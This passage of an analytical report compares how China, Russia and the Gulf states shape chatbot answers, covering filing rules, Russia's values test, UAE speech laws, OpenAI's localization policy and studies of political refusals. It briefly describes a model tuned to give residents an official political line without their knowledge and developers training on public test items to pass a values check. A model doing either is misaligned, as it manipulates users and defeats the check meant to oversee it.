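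The CAC's summary does not separate political content from fraud, pornography or a missing label, so readers can learn little from the totals about how often officials punish a company for what its chatbot says about the Party. The publicized cases involve more ordinary misconduct. According to Merits & Tree's February 2026 issue, internet regulators cracked down that month on people spreading falsehoods without an AI label, and the market regulator published five cases of unfair competition involving AI. The second phase of the CAC's campaign targets false information, violent and vulgar material, impersonation, harm to children and paid commenters.

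### Why foreign models stay out

Foreign chatbots rarely reach the review stage. The CAC can have them blocked under Article 20, and China's national internet filter already blocks ChatGPT. In early 2023, before the Measures existed, regulators reportedly told Tencent and Ant Group, which run WeChat and Alipay, not to give their users access to ChatGPT.

American developers also restrict access from China. OpenAI, which had never offered ChatGPT in mainland China, began blocking Chinese developers from its programming interface in July 2024. In September 2025, Anthropic stopped serving companies under majority Chinese ownership, wherever they operate. Even if China lifted its block, people in Shanghai could not sign up for these services in the normal way. A right to set AI behavior would have to overcome both the developers' refusal and China's own barriers.

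According to Sabio, a foreign developer seeking approval would need, among other things, a suitable Chinese company to make the application, internet licenses, appropriate servers in China and detailed records of training data collected abroad. A Chinese app maker cannot avoid these requirements by connecting to an unfiled foreign model, because registration is generally open only to apps that use a filed model. To file the foreign model, the app maker would need extensive technical evidence from the model's owner. Sabio therefore recommends that most foreign companies set up a Chinese entity and use a model filed in China.

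Qian found a few foreign companies on the register by late 2025, including Tesla. On July 15, 2026, the CAC published a list of the first seven approved smartphone services, and Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026) reports that they include Apple Intelligence and Samsung's Galaxy AI. But a foreign brand's products can use a Chinese model. Merits & Tree's July issue notes that several of Samsung's flagship phones will carry MiniCPM, a model from the Beijing start-up ModelBest. Sabio's list of well-known filed services does not include ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude.

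### Apple's Chinese models

Apple Intelligence is a set of features for writing, translation, image editing and similar tasks on Apple's devices. Apple launched it in the United States in October 2024 but needed approval to offer it in mainland China. According to Techlicious' *China Clears Apple Intelligence for Launch on iPhones*, Apple could not simply extend its American models to Chinese iPhones. It sought a local supplier, and in February 2025 Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, said Apple had talked to several Chinese companies and chosen Alibaba. The blog post *Apple Intelligence to Launch in China* (2026) cites a Reuters report, based on an unnamed source, that the features will use models from both Alibaba and Baidu.

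ChinaTechNews.com's *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026) reports that Apple needed a further clearance to launch after the CAC's approval in July 2026, and that the industry ministry then issued permits to add Alibaba's models to several iPhones. On October 15, Tim Cook, Apple's executive chairman, said that Apple Intelligence had approval for the Chinese market. A test version for developers followed in early November, according to AppleInsider's *Apple Intelligence arrives in China via iOS 27.3 developer beta* (2026). The official launch is due in December, according to China Daily's *Apple AI to intensify competition* (2026), more than two years after the American one.

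Apple will offer Chinese customers fewer AI features at first. The initial set includes live translation, writing tools and image cleanup, but not the new AI version of Siri, Apple's voice assistant, or the image generator Image Playground. Tools that generate text will be limited. Apple has held back some of the features with the most open-ended output, which are also the hardest to keep within China's rules, though that may not be the reason.

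It is unclear whether the approved service includes any American model. China Daily's *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai* (2026) lists three filing numbers in the license records for Apple's folding phone, one for "Apple Intelligence" and two for Alibaba's models, Qwen and Tongyi Wanxiang. The Apple Intelligence number might cover a small model that Apple trained itself. But under the rules Sabio describes, Apple would also need its own filing if it had fine-tuned a Chinese model or run an open-weight one independently.

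If the number covers Apple's own model, China has approved an American model through its ordinary procedure, without a treaty. If it does not, Apple has put Chinese models in its phones to reach Chinese customers. Either way, China used access to its market to make a foreign company submit to its review. It has not obtained a version of ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude that follows its output rules, which a treaty right to set AI behavior could provide.

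## What Russia demands

Russia does not require chatbots to pass a government review before public release, and its first law on large AI models does not change this. President Vladimir Putin signed Federal Law No. 243-FZ on July 26, 2026, and its general provisions took effect on September 1. It offers developers state support and possibly protected markets if they meet certain conditions, including that the model complies with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values."

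### Which models the law covers

The law applies to "large foundation models." These must have at least 1 billion parameters, serve as a basis for building other software and handle many different tasks, according to *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Pepeliaev Group. The size threshold is low, since a laptop can run a model with 1 billion parameters. *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026) lists Gemini, ChatGPT and DeepSeek as examples, along with two Russian models, YandexGPT from the internet company Yandex and GigaChat from the state-controlled bank Sber.

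*Russia's AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability* (Kuteynikov and Popovets, 2026) points out that the law may cover foreign developers if people in Russia can use their models. But the duties that apply to everyone are light. From March 2027, providers must tell users who owns the generated content and give them the option of labeling images, audio and video as made with AI. Heavier duties, such as security measures and technical documentation, apply only to developers of models with "sovereign" or "national" status.

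### Sovereign and national models

Either status requires a Russian developer. Russian public authorities, or Russian citizens with no other nationality, must control more than half the votes in the company. The model must answer users' requests and store their data in data centers that are in Russia and belong to Russian companies. It must also pass the check on law and values. The two statuses differ mainly in how much foreign technology they allow.

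| | Sovereign model | National model |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A Russian company controls every stage | A Russian company sets the essential characteristics |
| Foreign components | None | Allowed under an open-source license, including whole models |
| Reproducibility | The developer must be able to repeat the whole process, including training | Not required |

Without the national category, few Russian models would qualify. Novaya Gazeta Europe tested five leading Russian models and found that all but Sber's GigaChat were built on Alibaba's Qwen, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026). Yandex confirms in its documentation that it started training Alice AI from Qwen's parameters. Sber trains GigaChat from scratch, but its engineers modeled the architecture on DeepSeek's. An industry source told the news outlet RBC in June that Sber's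 model met the sovereign criteria and Yandex's met the national ones, according to Meduza's *Russia’s State Duma passes law regulating AI*.

Yandex needed no treaty to retrain Qwen, which is open-weight, and Alibaba has no say in how the result answers questions about Ukraine.

### What the status brings

The government can give developers of sovereign and national models money, property, guarantees and information. These developers may also train on copyrighted works without the owners' consent, if they obtained a copy lawfully or the work is freely accessible. Draft rules from November would also give them access to state data, except personal data and legally protected secrets, according to Life.ru's *Минцифры определило требования к ИИ-моделям* (2026).

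The government may also restrict certain uses to sovereign or national models. The law's explanatory note mentions sensitive facilities such as state information systems, according to Interfax's *Russian Federation Council approves law on developing AI technologies* (2026). Thotahewage and Tarasenko warn that the eventual list may be longer.

If a system in a reserved sector already uses another model on March 1, 2027, its owner can keep that model until September 1, 2032, as long as the data stays in Russia. For example, a ministry that runs DeepSeek on its own servers in Moscow would have five and a half years to replace it, while a ministry that sends its questions to a company's servers abroad would get no grace period.

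The law does not ban foreign models outside the reserved sectors, and it does not yet have penalties of its own. sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026) notes that companies will be liable for violations, but the authorities have not said what the punishment will be.

Russia can still pressure foreign services through its personal data law, which requires companies to first record Russian citizens' data in databases inside the country. Regulators used that law to block LinkedIn in 2016 and could use it to block a foreign chatbot.

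### What changed after the March 2026 draft

The Ministry of Digital Development published a much broader draft in March 2026. It covered AI in general, assigned liability to developers and operators, and set stricter requirements for a third category, "trusted" models, than for the other two. It also included a ban on cross-border AI systems, according to Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), another law firm's summary.

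Small Wars Journal's *For Russia, AI and “Traditional Values” are Part of the Same Security* (2026) reads the March draft as an extension of Russian military doctrine, which treats how people form their values as a battlefield. It quotes Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin, who said in 2024 that GigaChat and ChatGPT reflect "a different understanding of good and evil." That may explain why officials wanted restrictions, but not why they gave up the ban within four months. Russian businesses often build on foreign open-weight models, so a broad ban could have been expensive.

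Lawyers, companies and even organizations close to the government criticized the draft. A presidential council on civil law found that parts of it contradicted the Civil Code and undermined copyright. Kuteynikov and Popovets suspect that different interest groups wrote separate parts without coordinating. By June the government had replaced the draft with a narrower bill. The State Duma, the lower house of parliament, passed the bill in all three readings on July 7 and 8.

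The bill no longer included the ban, the trusted category or the liability rules, but it kept the reference to traditional values, which had also drawn questions. Natalya Kasperskaya, who heads the software company InfoWatch and lobbies for the Russian IT sector, still objected to the bill, saying that it gave the government too much power, ignored security, did little to protect citizens' rights and would cement a monopoly of Sber and Yandex.

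### Where the "traditional values" come from

The phrase "traditional values" refers to a list in a decree that Putin signed on November 9, 2022, *Указ Президента РФ от 09.11.2022 N 809*. The list begins with life, dignity, and human rights and freedoms. It also includes patriotism, service to the Fatherland, a strong family, creative labor, the priority of the spiritual over the material, mercy, justice, collectivism, historical memory and the unity of Russia's peoples. According to the journal article *Consolidation of traditional values in the legislation of Russia*, Russian legislation had not directly enshrined moral values in this way before.

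Much of the list would be uncontroversial anywhere, but some of the values can conflict. A woman who asks a chatbot whether to leave a violent husband might get one answer from a developer who puts dignity first and another from one who puts a strong family first. The decree is more specific about threats, which it says include the United States, other "unfriendly" states and some transnational corporations. It also condemns denying Russia's positive contribution to world history.

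The decree already affects state funding for culture. The culture ministry's *Методические рекомендации по оценке проектов и мероприятий* (2025) explains how to assess whether projects seeking state support fit the policy on traditional values. The AI law applies a similar condition to models.

### Speech laws that already apply

To qualify for either status, a model must also comply with Russian law, which strictly limits speech. Since March 2022, Russia has punished public actions that "discredit" its armed forces. A first offense brings a fine, and a second within a year can lead to prison. Knowingly spreading false information about the army is a separate crime, with a maximum sentence of 15 years.

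In December 2022, Russia extended its ban on "propaganda of nontraditional sexual relations" from material for minors to material for any audience. Companies can be fined up to 5 million rubles, about $61,000. A year later the Supreme Court declared the "international LGBT movement" extremist, which added the risk of criminal charges.

These laws were not written for chatbots, and how they apply is unclear. A company could argue that a chatbot's answer is not a public action because it normally appears on one person's screen. A prosecutor could reply that the company offers the same service to millions of people. The crime of spreading false information also requires knowledge that the information is false, which would be hard to prove if a model generated it.

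Politicians can cause trouble for a developer even without a court case. In 2023 Sergei Mironov, leader of the party A Just Russia, asked the prosecutor general to examine Sber's image generator, Kandinsky, for allegedly creating a negative image of Russia. Kuteynikov and Popovets note that the four main Russian developers, Sber, Yandex, T-Bank and the phone company MTS, all depend on state licenses, contracts and goodwill. They therefore have good reason to avoid offending officials.

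### The proposed values test

The law leaves the procedure for checking a model to the government. In August 2026, the newspaper Vedomosti reported that the ministry was drafting the procedure with the Federal Security Service (FSB) and the agency for technical security and export control. Accredited laboratories would test a model's answers and try to get around its safeguards, and the ministry would make the final decision.

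The ministry published draft rules on November 27 that set out a somewhat different procedure. Коммерсантъ's *«Суверенность» модели обойдется ИИ-разработчикам почти в 500 млн рублей* (2026) reports that a single body, the Ivannikov Institute for System Programming of the Russian Academy of Sciences, would test the models. A developer would first run its own tests, then describe the model's architecture, components and training to the institute. It would also have to let the institute ask the model as many questions as it wanted, on any subject. A government commission would grant or refuse the status, and the ministry would enter approved models in a register.

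The institute would compare a model's answers with reference material, partly by using other AI models as graders, according to *Минцифры разработало правила проверки ИИ-моделей в России на соответствие традиционным ценностям* (2026), a report by the independent Russian broadcaster TV Rain. The test tasks would be public and would change at most once a year, so a developer could train its model on them and pass, even if the model still gave unwelcome answers to other questions. The institute's unlimited access would help it catch this if it asked questions of its own.

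Developers may also help decide what counts as a good answer. In August, Yandex presented the government with a plan for a national set of test tasks and model answers, according to Аргументы Недели's *Нейросети пропустят через духовно-нравственный фильтр* (2026). If the plan is adopted, Yandex would have helped design a test that its own models need to pass.

The test itself should be cheap. The ministry estimates that the rules could affect 1,490 developers and that compliance would cost them 498 million rubles in total over six years, or about 334,000 rubles ($4,100) each. But the ministry counted every owner of registered Russian software that appears to use AI, and few of those companies have a large model of their own.

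The hardware requirement is a much bigger obstacle. Each computing cluster a developer uses would need at least 1 exaflop of capacity (10¹⁸ operations per second) for a national model and 4 exaflops for a sovereign one. An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second in a format common in AI training, so the minimums correspond to about 1,000 and 4,000 chips, or 125 and 500 servers with eight chips each. Western export controls bar Russia from buying such chips, and bne IntelliNews reports that gray-market imports fell from thousands of servers in 2024 to dozens in 2026. A newcomer would struggle to build even the smaller cluster, which supports Kasperskaya's complaint about a monopoly.

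The rules were still drafts at the end of November. The ministry plans to bring them into force on March 1, 2027.

### How this differs from China's system

China requires acceptable answers before a chatbot can be offered to the public, while Russia requires them for receiving benefits. The table compares China's current system with Russia's law and draft rules.

| | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|
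| Who must pass a test | Nearly every provider offering its own model to the public | Developers who want sovereign or national status |
| Result of failing | The company cannot lawfully launch the service | The company can offer the model without the status |
| Who tests | The company, then internet regulators | The company, then a state research institute |
| Test questions | The company updates its own at least monthly; officials' questions are secret | Public tasks that change at most once a year |
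| Foreign models | Need a filing that few could obtain | Allowed, except where the government reserves a use for Russian models |

Russia's test is formally voluntary, but the government can make it harder to avoid by reserving more uses for approved models. A company with a consumer chatbot could ignore the test if only government databases were reserved, but most large developers would need to pass if banks, hospitals and schools were added. Even then, the law would give officials no direct control over the answers of consumer chatbots whose developers had not sought approved status, so Russia would still rely on its speech laws and its influence over those companies.

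The law also shows that the Russian government wants more than acceptable answers. Even if a version of ChatGPT passed the values test, it could not become a sovereign or national model, because OpenAI is an American company. A Russian partner could not build a national model on rented access to ChatGPT either, because a national model's foreign components must have an open-source license.

According to TV Rain, Putin argued that a model trained on "foreign values" quietly passes them on to people, and that Russia must therefore control the safety, quality and behavior of its own models. Life.ru reports that he also demanded that Russia not depend on an "off button" abroad. A treaty right to set AI behavior could address the worry about foreign values, but a foreign supplier could still switch the model off.

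## What the Gulf states demand and obtain

To influence AI outputs, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Qatar rely on general speech laws, on AI models that state bodies own or fund, and on deals with American suppliers. The Gulf monarchies have no equivalent of China's review of chatbots or Russia's planned values test. The UAE has gone furthest with the supplier deals. In February 2026 OpenAI was building a version of ChatGPT for the Emirati government, and someone who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped it would follow the monarchy's political line.

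### The UAE's media law

The UAE government's main rules on published content are in its *Federal Decree by Law No. (55) of 2023 Concerning Media Regulation* (2023). Article 17 requires everyone who works in media to respect religious beliefs, the system of government, its symbols and institutions, and the state's domestic and foreign policy. They must also avoid anything that might harm foreign relations, national unity, the currency or the economy.

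The UAE government's *Regulation of Administrative Violations and Penalties* (2025) sets fines for each kind of violation in four degrees of severity. Some of them, in dirhams (one million dirhams is about $272,000):

| Violation | Least severe | Most severe |
|---|---|---|
| Offending Islam or another religion | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Disrespecting the system of government, its symbols or institutions | 50,000 | 500,000 |
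| Disrespecting the state's domestic or foreign policy | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Undermining national unity | 30,000 | 250,000 |
| Publishing false news or forged documents | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Spreading rumors or misleading information | 10,000 | 80,000 |

The fine for disrespecting government policy can therefore be five times the fine for false news. Neither Article 17 nor the list of fines makes an exception for true statements.

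It is unclear whether a chatbot's answer counts as media content. The law defines media outlets to include "any modern or future technology that may be integrated into the media sector," which could easily cover a chatbot. But the law exempts private correspondence, and a conversation between one user and a chatbot looks a lot like that. If the user posts the answer on Instagram, the exemption no longer applies, and the user is responsible for the post.

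Article 12 also requires licenses for apps that display foreign media content, and regulators could try to apply this requirement to ChatGPT's app. But licensing an app is very different from China's practice of testing a model with questions before its release.

### Emirati rules on AI content

In September 2025 the UAE Media Council, then the regulator, issued a statement that deals with AI directly. Aletihad, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, reports the council's position that using AI to depict national symbols or public figures without prior official approval violates the media content standards. The council also warned against using AI to spread misinformation, incite hatred, defame people or attack society's values. The National Media Authority repeated the warning about images a year later, according to Ata, in *Using AI to create images of public figures?*

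Read literally, the rule covers flattering pictures as well as insulting ones. Someone who generates a heroic portrait of the president for National Day and posts it without permission would break it. But the council addressed social media users, media companies and content creators. It did not order AI developers to block such pictures in their image generators, though a cautious company might do so anyway.

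The UAE's 2021 cybercrime law applies to ordinary users as well as the media. A government awareness campaign in October 2026 reminded residents that online insults and defamation can bring jail and fines of up to 500,000 dirhams, according to Emirates 24|7's *UAE warns online insults and defamation can lead to fines* (2026). The law also punishes people who use the internet to spread false news or to damage the reputation of the state and its institutions. One article covers people who create or modify bots to spread false information. It was written with fake accounts in mind, and a prosecutor would have to show intent to spread falsehoods, which is hard to do when a company's chatbot makes a mistake.

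Other UAE rules on AI are narrower. Scene Now's *UAE Becomes First Country to Regulate AI in Election Campaigns* (2026) reports that the National Elections Committee requires disclosure, review and monitoring of AI in campaigns for the Federal National Council, an advisory assembly that is half elected and half appointed. A decree-law reported in December 2026 governs how federal agencies use AI. It requires human oversight, risk assessment and a right to challenge decisions, according to Al Amir's *UAE issues landmark law regulating AI use in federal entities*. It does not govern what a public chatbot may say about officials.

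Lawyers who advise companies in the UAE describe much the same situation. According to the legal publisher Chambers, the authorities currently deal with the risks of AI and synthetic media through existing laws, such as the cybercrime law. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) reports that Emirati intellectual property law does not yet define generative AI or foundation models.

### Saudi Arabia and Qatar

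Saudi speech law is harsher, and its wording fits chatbots better. Article 6 of the Anti-Cyber Crime Law of 2007 punishes people who produce, prepare, send or store material that harms public order, religious values, public morals or privacy. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine of 3 million riyals ($800,000). Because the article covers production and storage as well as publication, it could apply to a chatbot's answer that only one user ever sees. The article does not specify whether the user or the company counts as the producer of that answer. Under the counterterrorism law of 2017, portraying the king or crown prince in a way that brings religion or justice into disrepute carries five to ten years in prison.

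The Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) published two sets of generative AI guidelines in January 2024, one for government employees and one for the public. They recommend precautions against risks such as deepfakes, fabricated information and leaks of sensitive data. The guidelines are advisory, carry no penalties of their own and do not require models to pass a political test.

Two Qatari laws restrict speech, though neither was written for generative AI. The 2014 cybercrime law allows up to three years in prison for false news that endangers public order or for online content that violates "social values or principles." The penal code allows up to five years for publicly criticizing the emir.

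The table separates the general speech laws from the rules about AI.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Written for AI? |
|---|---|---|
| UAE media law and schedule of fines | Media companies and people who publish | No |
| UAE statements on AI images | People and companies that publish the images | Yes |
| UAE election policy | Election campaigns | Yes |
| UAE cybercrime law | Anyone online | No, apart from the article on bots |
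| Saudi cybercrime and counterterrorism laws | Anyone | No |
| Saudi generative AI guidelines | Nobody; they are advice | Yes |
| Qatari cybercrime law and penal code | Anyone | No |

None of the three countries appears to require developers to get approval for a chatbot's political answers before release. A foreign company therefore has no official test to pass and no list of questions its model must refuse. It has to guess how a prosecutor would read phrases such as "social values."

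### Models that belong to the state

All three governments have also paid for their own models, which gives them control over every stage after the choice of a starting model.

| Model | Country | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon | UAE | Technology Innovation Institute, an Abu Dhabi government research center |
| Jais | UAE | Units of the AI company G42, with Abu Dhabi's AI university and the American chipmaker Cerebras |
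| ALLaM | Saudi Arabia | First SDAIA, now Humain, a company owned by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund |
| Fanar | Qatar | Qatar Computing Research Institute, with government backing |

The makers talk mostly about language and culture. The Technology Innovation Institute said it trained Falcon Arabic, released in 2025, on text originally written in Arabic, including regional dialects, rather than on translations. Humain launched Humain Chat in August 2025. The chatbot runs on a 34-billion-parameter version of ALLaM, and Humain promotes it as fluent in Arabic and rooted in Islamic and Middle Eastern culture and values.

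Fanar's developers describe how the system handles religious questions in their technical report of January 2025. A program called an orchestrator routes each question to the part of the system that should handle it. For questions about Islam, the system searches a collection of religious texts for relevant passages and gives them to the language model to use in its answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. An answer about the rules of fasting while traveling should therefore be based on those texts instead of whatever the model learned from the internet. Whoever chooses the texts can change the answers without retraining the model. The same method would work for politics if the collection contained official speeches, though Fanar's developers do not describe such a use.

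The makers publish much less about political answers, and they may not need written rules on them. Saudi Arabia's crown prince chairs Humain, and G42's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. An engineer at either company can guess that management would object to a chatbot that recommends abolishing the monarchy.

Some of these models began as American ones. SDAIA started several early versions of ALLaM from Meta's Llama 2, and one of Fanar's two original language models began as Google's Gemma 2. As Yandex did with Qwen, the developers could retrain a foreign open-weight model without asking for the right to influence its behavior.

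### The ChatGPT project with G42

The UAE nevertheless went to OpenAI for a customized chatbot. Albergotti (2026) reported the project for the news site Semafor on February 6, in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*. His sources differ in what they confirm.

| Claim | Source |
|---|---|
| OpenAI is designing a tuned version of ChatGPT for use by the UAE's government | OpenAI officials |
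| The tuning will accommodate the local language, political outlook and speech restrictions | Unnamed people familiar with the matter |
| The UAE hopes the chatbot will project a political line consistent with the monarchy's | One unnamed person who worked on the project |

OpenAI officials thus confirmed who the customer was but not the political content. The last claim describes what the UAE wanted, and OpenAI may have refused it. The details were still under discussion, and Albergotti wrote that the finished version "may" come with content restrictions. OpenAI would keep offering the global ChatGPT in the UAE alongside the new version, adjusting the global one where Emirati law prohibits content.

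According to Albergotti, OpenAI adapts ChatGPT to a country through post-training. To improve the model's use of an Arabic dialect, for example, OpenAI can make small changes that help it use the samples of that dialect already in its training data.

Amrani (2026), discussing the Semafor article on a blog about the Arab world, asked why the UAE did not rely on its own models, even if they were less advanced. The UAE most likely wants better performance than those models offer. Albergotti writes that only the United States and China can build frontier models like those behind ChatGPT. Officials who draft contracts or analyze budgets would notice the weaker performance of a UAE model such as Falcon, however well it handles the local dialect.

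The UAE also had unusual bargaining power. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company backed by G42, bought shares in OpenAI in October 2025 at a valuation of $500 billion. In February, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was trying to raise another $50 billion. G42 was building a one-gigawatt data center campus in the UAE as part of Stargate, OpenAI's infrastructure project. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* announced that the UAE would be the first country to "enable ChatGPT nationwide." Microsoft also had money at stake, having announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42 in April 2024, according to CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*.

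Neither OpenAI nor G42 appears to have announced the release of the customized ChatGPT. Their business relationship has grown in the meantime. On November 2, 2026, OpenAI signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi, which Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*, and Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* describe:

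- The Abu Dhabi government is converting some of its regulations into a form AI can read, so that OpenAI's models can help officials check applications for permits and certificates. A pilot already covers food imports.
- The state oil company ADNOC will use OpenAI's models across its operations.
- Mubadala, a sovereign investor, will use them to analyze investments.
- Inception42, a G42 subsidiary, will spend five years helping to bring OpenAI's models into government, businesses and education.

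Neither account mentions a ChatGPT with its own political outlook. A senior Abu Dhabi official said the government's partnership with OpenAI began early in 2026 (Essaid, 2026, *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times*). That fits the timing of Semafor's report, but the customized ChatGPT may be a separate project, or the two sides may have dropped it.

The permit project shows how much control a government can get over a model's work on a non-political task. Abu Dhabi supplies the rules, and the model checks each application against them. Officials can trace each assessment to the rule behind it, and they make the final decision. The project's models run on chips in the UAE, but OpenAI still controls them, and the Emirati government cannot retrain them as it could Falcon.

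Saudi Arabia has made deals with American suppliers too. In November 2025 Humain and Elon Musk's company xAI announced plans to build a large data center in the kingdom and deploy xAI's chatbot, Grok, nationwide. They did not announce any Saudi control over Grok's political answers.

### What OpenAI says it will and will not change

On the day Semafor published its report, OpenAI explained its approach to localization, which means adapting a global model to a particular country, in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026). The document builds on the Model Spec, the company's public rules for its models.

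OpenAI sets limits, which it calls red lines, on every deployment of its models, including those for governments. It will not let the models enable severe harms such as violence, terrorism, persecution or mass surveillance. It also rules out using them for targeted or large-scale exclusion or manipulation, for undermining human autonomy, or for "eroding participation in civic processes." Separately, it commits to protecting people's privacy.

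OpenAI makes further promises about products it provides directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. Localization can affect language and tone but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented." If the law requires it to leave something out, OpenAI will tell the user in each affected answer what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information. It will also identify any information it adds.

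The only localized version OpenAI names is a pilot for students in Estonia, which incorporates the country's curriculum and teaching methods. Estonia is a democracy, and adapting a math lesson to its curriculum doesn't conflict with the promise about facts. The pilot therefore provides little evidence of how OpenAI would handle an authoritarian government's political demands.

A year earlier, OpenAI had described its international program in much more political terms. It launched OpenAI for Countries to spread "democratic AI," which it said included preventing governments from using AI to amass control (OpenAI, 2025). It offered partner countries local data centers and customized versions of ChatGPT for their citizens, and expected them to invest in Stargate in return. The UAE, which Freedom House rates Not Free, fits the program's commercial terms far better than its democratic aims.

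### Three requests under the policy

A government could ask OpenAI to make ChatGPT speak the local dialect, to leave out unlawful content with a notice that it has done so, or to favor the monarchy's political line. OpenAI's policy treats these requests differently, and whether a request is allowed can also depend on who uses the product.

| Request | ChatGPT for the public | Version for the government |
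|---|---|---|
| Speak the dialect | Allowed | Allowed |
| Leave out unlawful content, with a notice | Allowed | Probably allowed; OpenAI does not clearly promise a notice |
| Favor the monarchy's political line | Prohibited | Not clearly prohibited |

In early 2024, United Nations experts said there were credible allegations that the UAE had sent weapons to the Rapid Support Forces, a Sudanese paramilitary group. The UAE denies sending them. If a user asked about the war in Sudan, ChatGPT could explain both positions in Emirati Arabic under the policy, because only the language of the answer would change.

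Suppose the government then argued that the allegations were unlawful under Article 17, which demands respect for foreign policy. If OpenAI accepted that argument, ChatGPT could report the UAE's denial and add a notice that it had withheld information about the country's foreign policy because of Emirati law. That answer would comply with OpenAI's rule on legal omissions but break its promise to give a balanced account of the facts. The policy sets no limit on how much a vague law can remove before balance takes priority.

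A user who sees the notice learns that something is missing and can look for it elsewhere. The government may dislike the notice because putting one under every answer about Sudan would reveal the censorship to people who had not suspected it.

The notice also limits how OpenAI can remove the information. A filter that deletes a passage can add a notice in its place. But if OpenAI post-trains the model to avoid the subject, its answers may give no sign that anything is missing. To keep its promise, OpenAI would have to train the model to include the notice too, and test whether it does so reliably. Albergotti notes that models are somewhat unpredictable and that users can get around their restrictions, so some answers would probably contain the banned information and others might lack the notice.

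A version of ChatGPT that favored the monarchy's line might state as fact that the UAE has sent no weapons and call the allegations hostile propaganda. OpenAI's promise about the substance and balance of facts clearly rules this out for the public version of ChatGPT. OpenAI could still quote the government's statement and label it as an addition.

The promise may not cover the G42 project, because OpenAI limits it to products it provides directly to consumers, and its officials said this version was for the government. There is little to object to if a press officer uses this version to draft a statement defending Emirati policy, since companies and governments have long paid people to write in their favor and the press officer knows whose view the text represents.

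A government website that offers the same chatbot to residents is a harder case. Someone asking about a visa could follow up with a question about Sudan and receive the official line without knowing that anyone had tuned the model to favor it. That could count as large-scale manipulation, which OpenAI's red lines prohibit everywhere, but OpenAI would decide whether it did. The UAE plans a public assistant of this kind, called Mira. Al Amir reports that the cabinet reviewed the plans in November and that all users of government services should be able to access Mira from March 2027. Al Amir does not name the underlying model or describe how Mira will answer political questions.

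OpenAI can also change its policy, because it wrote the Model Spec, interprets it and keeps revising it. Outsiders can test the public ChatGPT by asking about Sudan from an Emirati internet address and checking for a notice, but they could not test a version that only officials can use.

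## What models actually say about these governments

Researchers have put the same political questions to Chinese, Russian and Western models, often thousands of times, and compared the answers. Chinese models refuse far more questions about Chinese politics than American models. But American models give more favorable answers about China's government in Chinese than in English, and several are reluctant to help criticize authoritarian rulers even when the user is in a free country.

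### Refusals by Chinese models

The most detailed comparison is Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (PNAS Nexus, February 2026). Pan and Xu compiled 145 questions about Chinese politics from three sources: events censored on social media, events in Human Rights Watch's reports on China, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually.

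Pan and Xu put the questions to four Chinese and five American models. They asked each question in 100 separate conversations because a model can answer a question once and refuse it the next time. They could not complete all 100 with Baidu's Ernie Bot. They counted short replies with phrases such as "sorry" or "I cannot" as refusals. This method matched human judgment more than 90 percent of the time.

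| Model | Country | Year tested | Refusal rate in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | China | 2023 | 60 percent |
| DeepSeek | China | 2025 | About 36 percent |
| Ernie Bot | China | 2023 | 32 percent |
| ChatGLM | China | 2023 | 10 percent |
| Llama 2, "uncensored" version | United States | 2023 | 2.8 percent |
| Llama 2, GPT-4 | United States | 2023 | Between 0 and 2.8 percent |
| GPT-3.5 | United States | 2023 | 0 percent |
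| GPT-4o | United States | 2025 | 0 percent |

When the Chinese models did answer, they generally wrote less than the American ones. Pan and Xu also checked accuracy, and called an answer "completely inaccurate" if it left out the key facts. An answer about Gao Yu, for example, had to mention that she is a journalist who was arrested. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the GPT models. But BaiChuan and ChatGLM, at about 8 percent, did no worse than the GPT models, so the Chinese and American models differ much less clearly in accuracy than in how often they refuse.

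The inaccurate answers took three forms. Some disputed the premise of the question, as when one Chinese model, asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, replied that no official information in China identified him as an activist. Others left out the main point, such as an answer about internet censorship that never mentioned the national filter and said the government manages the internet "in accordance with the law." The rest contained invented facts, such as one model's description of Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

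A user who gets a refusal at least knows that something is missing, while one who has never heard of Liu might believe the invented biography. The invention may not be deliberate, though, since gaps in the training data can also cause it.

### Why the gap does not prove that the law caused it

Chinese models might refuse more often for reasons other than legal pressure. One possible reason is that older censorship has left gaps in Chinese training text. Chinese developers may also have had less money and computing power, or customers who wanted different things.

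To test the first explanation, Pan and Xu also asked every model except Ernie Bot the questions in English. If gaps in Chinese text were the full explanation, Chinese models should have answered much more freely in English. All the models refused less in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models.

They then looked separately at 30 of the 145 questions, on subjects that the Chinese government allows people to discuss, such as regulations, some historical events and the official biographies of top leaders. The Chinese models refused these far less often, and their answers were about as long as the American models'. A model that refused because it was weak or overcautious in general should have refused these too. Because these 30 questions also count toward the overall refusal rates, the rates for the other 115 must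 be higher. If DeepSeek had answered all 30, for example, its overall rate of 36 percent would mean that it refused about 45 percent of the rest.

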